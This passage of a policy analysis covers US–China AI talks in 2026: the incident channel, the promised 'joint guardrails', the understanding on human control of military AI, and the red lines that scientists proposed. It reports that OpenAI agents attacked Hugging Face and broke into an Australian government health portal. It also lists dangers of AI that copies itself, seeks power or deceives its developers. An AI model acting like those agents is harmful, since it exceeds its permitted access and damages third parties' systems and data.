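Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue. They also lead the two countries' trade talks, and the first session took place as part of the eighth round of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting had also been a "first" dialogue, so the two governments had in effect started again, with finance and trade officials replacing the diplomats and security officials who went to Geneva.

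The change has some advantages because Bessent and He meet often and can trade concessions across subjects. That might help if China ever asked for chips in return for a limit on AI. But a fight over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too. Officials used to bargaining may also be tempted to hold back a safety measure that both sides want until they get something in return.

### Two accounts of one agreement

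Each government published its own list of results when Xi's visit ended. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, and the seventh is about AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
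| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not on the list |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Pace of development | No limit reported | No limit |

The two lists match on everything either government would have to do. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what sort of notice each side would give the other.

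The two governments disagree about whether they settled on a name for the technology. The White House says both leaders adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, and Mint quotes it as saying that all parties could "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", which suggests they hadn't reached one. The term could mislead people who favour restraint, since Trump uses it for any AI. Since the governments disagree about the name, they may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

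Both sides made statements around the summit that went beyond what they signed. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xinhua also quotes Trump as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that a social media account run by China's state broadcaster went further, listing loss of control among the dangers the two countries should face together. That is closer to the concern behind calls for a pause than anything in the eight points, but a broadcaster's commentary doesn't commit the government.

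American officials quickly said what they didn't want the agreement to become. Trump said the next day that he didn't want to merge the two countries' AI programmes. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The September agreement is good evidence that both governments think AI could cause incidents worth warning each other about, but it gives no reason to believe that either thinks those incidents call for slower development.

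### What the incident channel could do

Both governments have a good deal to do before the channel can carry useful warnings. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

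Specialists who spoke to VOA have different incidents in mind:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other computer systems in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

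The attack on Hugging Face would count under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, so the American government couldn't have told Beijing any sooner, whatever the threshold and however good the hotline. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there might spend days wondering whether the American state had attacked them.

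An analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research says in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话* that it is often hard to tell quickly whether an AI incident is the work of a state, an individual or nobody in particular. A government that receives a call saying "this was an accident" has to decide whether to believe it. The channel would help most if the two sides had already shared enough about past incidents to make such a call credible. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high, if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

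None of this would slow AI development. A working channel would make the race slightly less dangerous, mainly by reducing the chance of an accidental war. It could still help with a later limit on AI, because a government that requires its companies to report accidents will know more about what happens in their laboratories.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

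His reasoning is strongest against a permanent freeze, since a country that expects to overtake its rival has the most to lose from one. It is less convincing against a temporary pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower that has caught up accepts a mutual pause when the harm from losing control is about half what it would take to persuade a follower well behind. If that is right, a narrower gap could make Beijing easier to persuade, though it might make Washington harder to persuade.

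### Bessent's offer

Bessent set out what he wanted from the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Reuters' account of his prepared remarks appears in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

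The part about testing matters most for restraint. One mild speed limit would require developers to test a model before each increase in capability. Two governments with different tests would struggle to agree on whether a model had passed, so comparing methods is a sensible first step towards such a rule. But a country can learn from its rival's tests without delaying releases, and Bessent didn't propose any delay. He presented the exchange as a way to manage risk while the two countries continued to compete.

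UDN, a Taiwanese news site, later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants. The confirmed date is evidence that both wanted to keep talking, but not that they met or decided anything.

### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the officials who joined them, mostly from the diplomacy, trade and finance ministries. Neither delegation included a science minister or an AI adviser.

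According to Xinhua, Trump suggested more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used Trump's term only when reporting his remarks, and used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The White House had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, so the American account comes mainly from interviews and a press briefing.

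In these remarks, Trump went further than he had before. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have at least minimal limits on the technology. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01). On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

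This is the closest either president has come to announcing a joint limit on AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the APEC summit that he would not allow "globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible, because a deal between two presidents would leave out the United Nations and the G20, the group of large economies, which the United States has asked not to govern AI. Trump may object more to other countries having a say than to the limits themselves.

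There are also reasons not to read much into it. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a rule about nuclear weapons to a cap on training runs. At the same briefing, Trump said he would keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. His party had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and he had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology failures, so he had reasons at home to sound more careful. Xinhua's account doesn't mention joint guardrails, so only one side has announced them and they aren't yet an agreement.

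In September Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. By late November he was presenting a limit agreed with China as an achievement. He may not have changed his mind about the danger, but he evidently no longer thought such a limit would make him look weak.

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

Bessent announced the other result from Shenzhen, an understanding that people should take part in major military decisions. It is wider than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much less firm. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

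Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first description but might not fall under the second.

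"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people. He says China's army wants AI because it could help commanders decide faster than their enemies. The American armed forces want the same advantage, so a strict version of the rule would require both countries to give up some of that speed. Agreeing to one in writing would therefore be better evidence of restraint than the nuclear promise.

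At the September summit, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to the Chinese list. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could matter as much, because officers who can reach each other quickly would be less likely to mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack.

### What scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed the red line against AI that copies or improves itself, along with red lines against AI that seeks undue power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks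 by itself, or deceives its developers about any of this.

In Venice that September, the participants asked governments to set up national AI safety authorities that would register advanced models, report incidents to each other, and agree in advance on warning signs that call for action. They also wanted developers to show that a model was safe once its capabilities crossed certain thresholds. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

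These proposals would restrict development as well as spread information. A developer that had to prove its model safe might have to stop work until it could. The proposals also provide some of the definitions that the official agreements lack, which the two governments could use to write a threshold for their incident channel.

But the scientists can't bind anyone, and the organisers invite people who already worry about these dangers. The statements show that informed people from both countries can agree on specific limits, but not that most researchers in either country would, let alone the officials who decide.

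### From talking to slowing down

The agreements look quite different when ranked by how much each would restrict AI development:

| Kind of agreement | How far the two governments have got |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about risks | Both have published an agreement to hold talks, and one session took place in September |
| Warning each other of accidents | Both have agreed in writing to set up a channel, but have not published its rules |
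| Keeping people in charge of weapons | Both have published a promise on nuclear weapons; only the United States has described a wider one |
| Ruling out certain AI systems | Trump has promised "joint guardrails" without saying what they would rule out |
| Limiting the pace or level of development | Nothing |

The first three rows cover everything that both governments have put in writing, and none of it requires either government to give up anything it is likely to want. Even two countries in deadlock, each of which would rather race than stop, could gain from a hotline. We therefore can't tell from these agreements whether Washington and Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

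The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 is a useful comparison. Both countries went on building missiles, and they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then, each had satellites that could count the other's launch sites.

Trump and Xi have another chance to go further when they meet at the G20 in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened to retaliate against the new chip rule. If the AI talks continued through a serious trade fight, that would be better evidence that both governments value them than another friendly summit. A joint rule that made a company wait, such as a test that a model had to pass before release, would be even stronger evidence.
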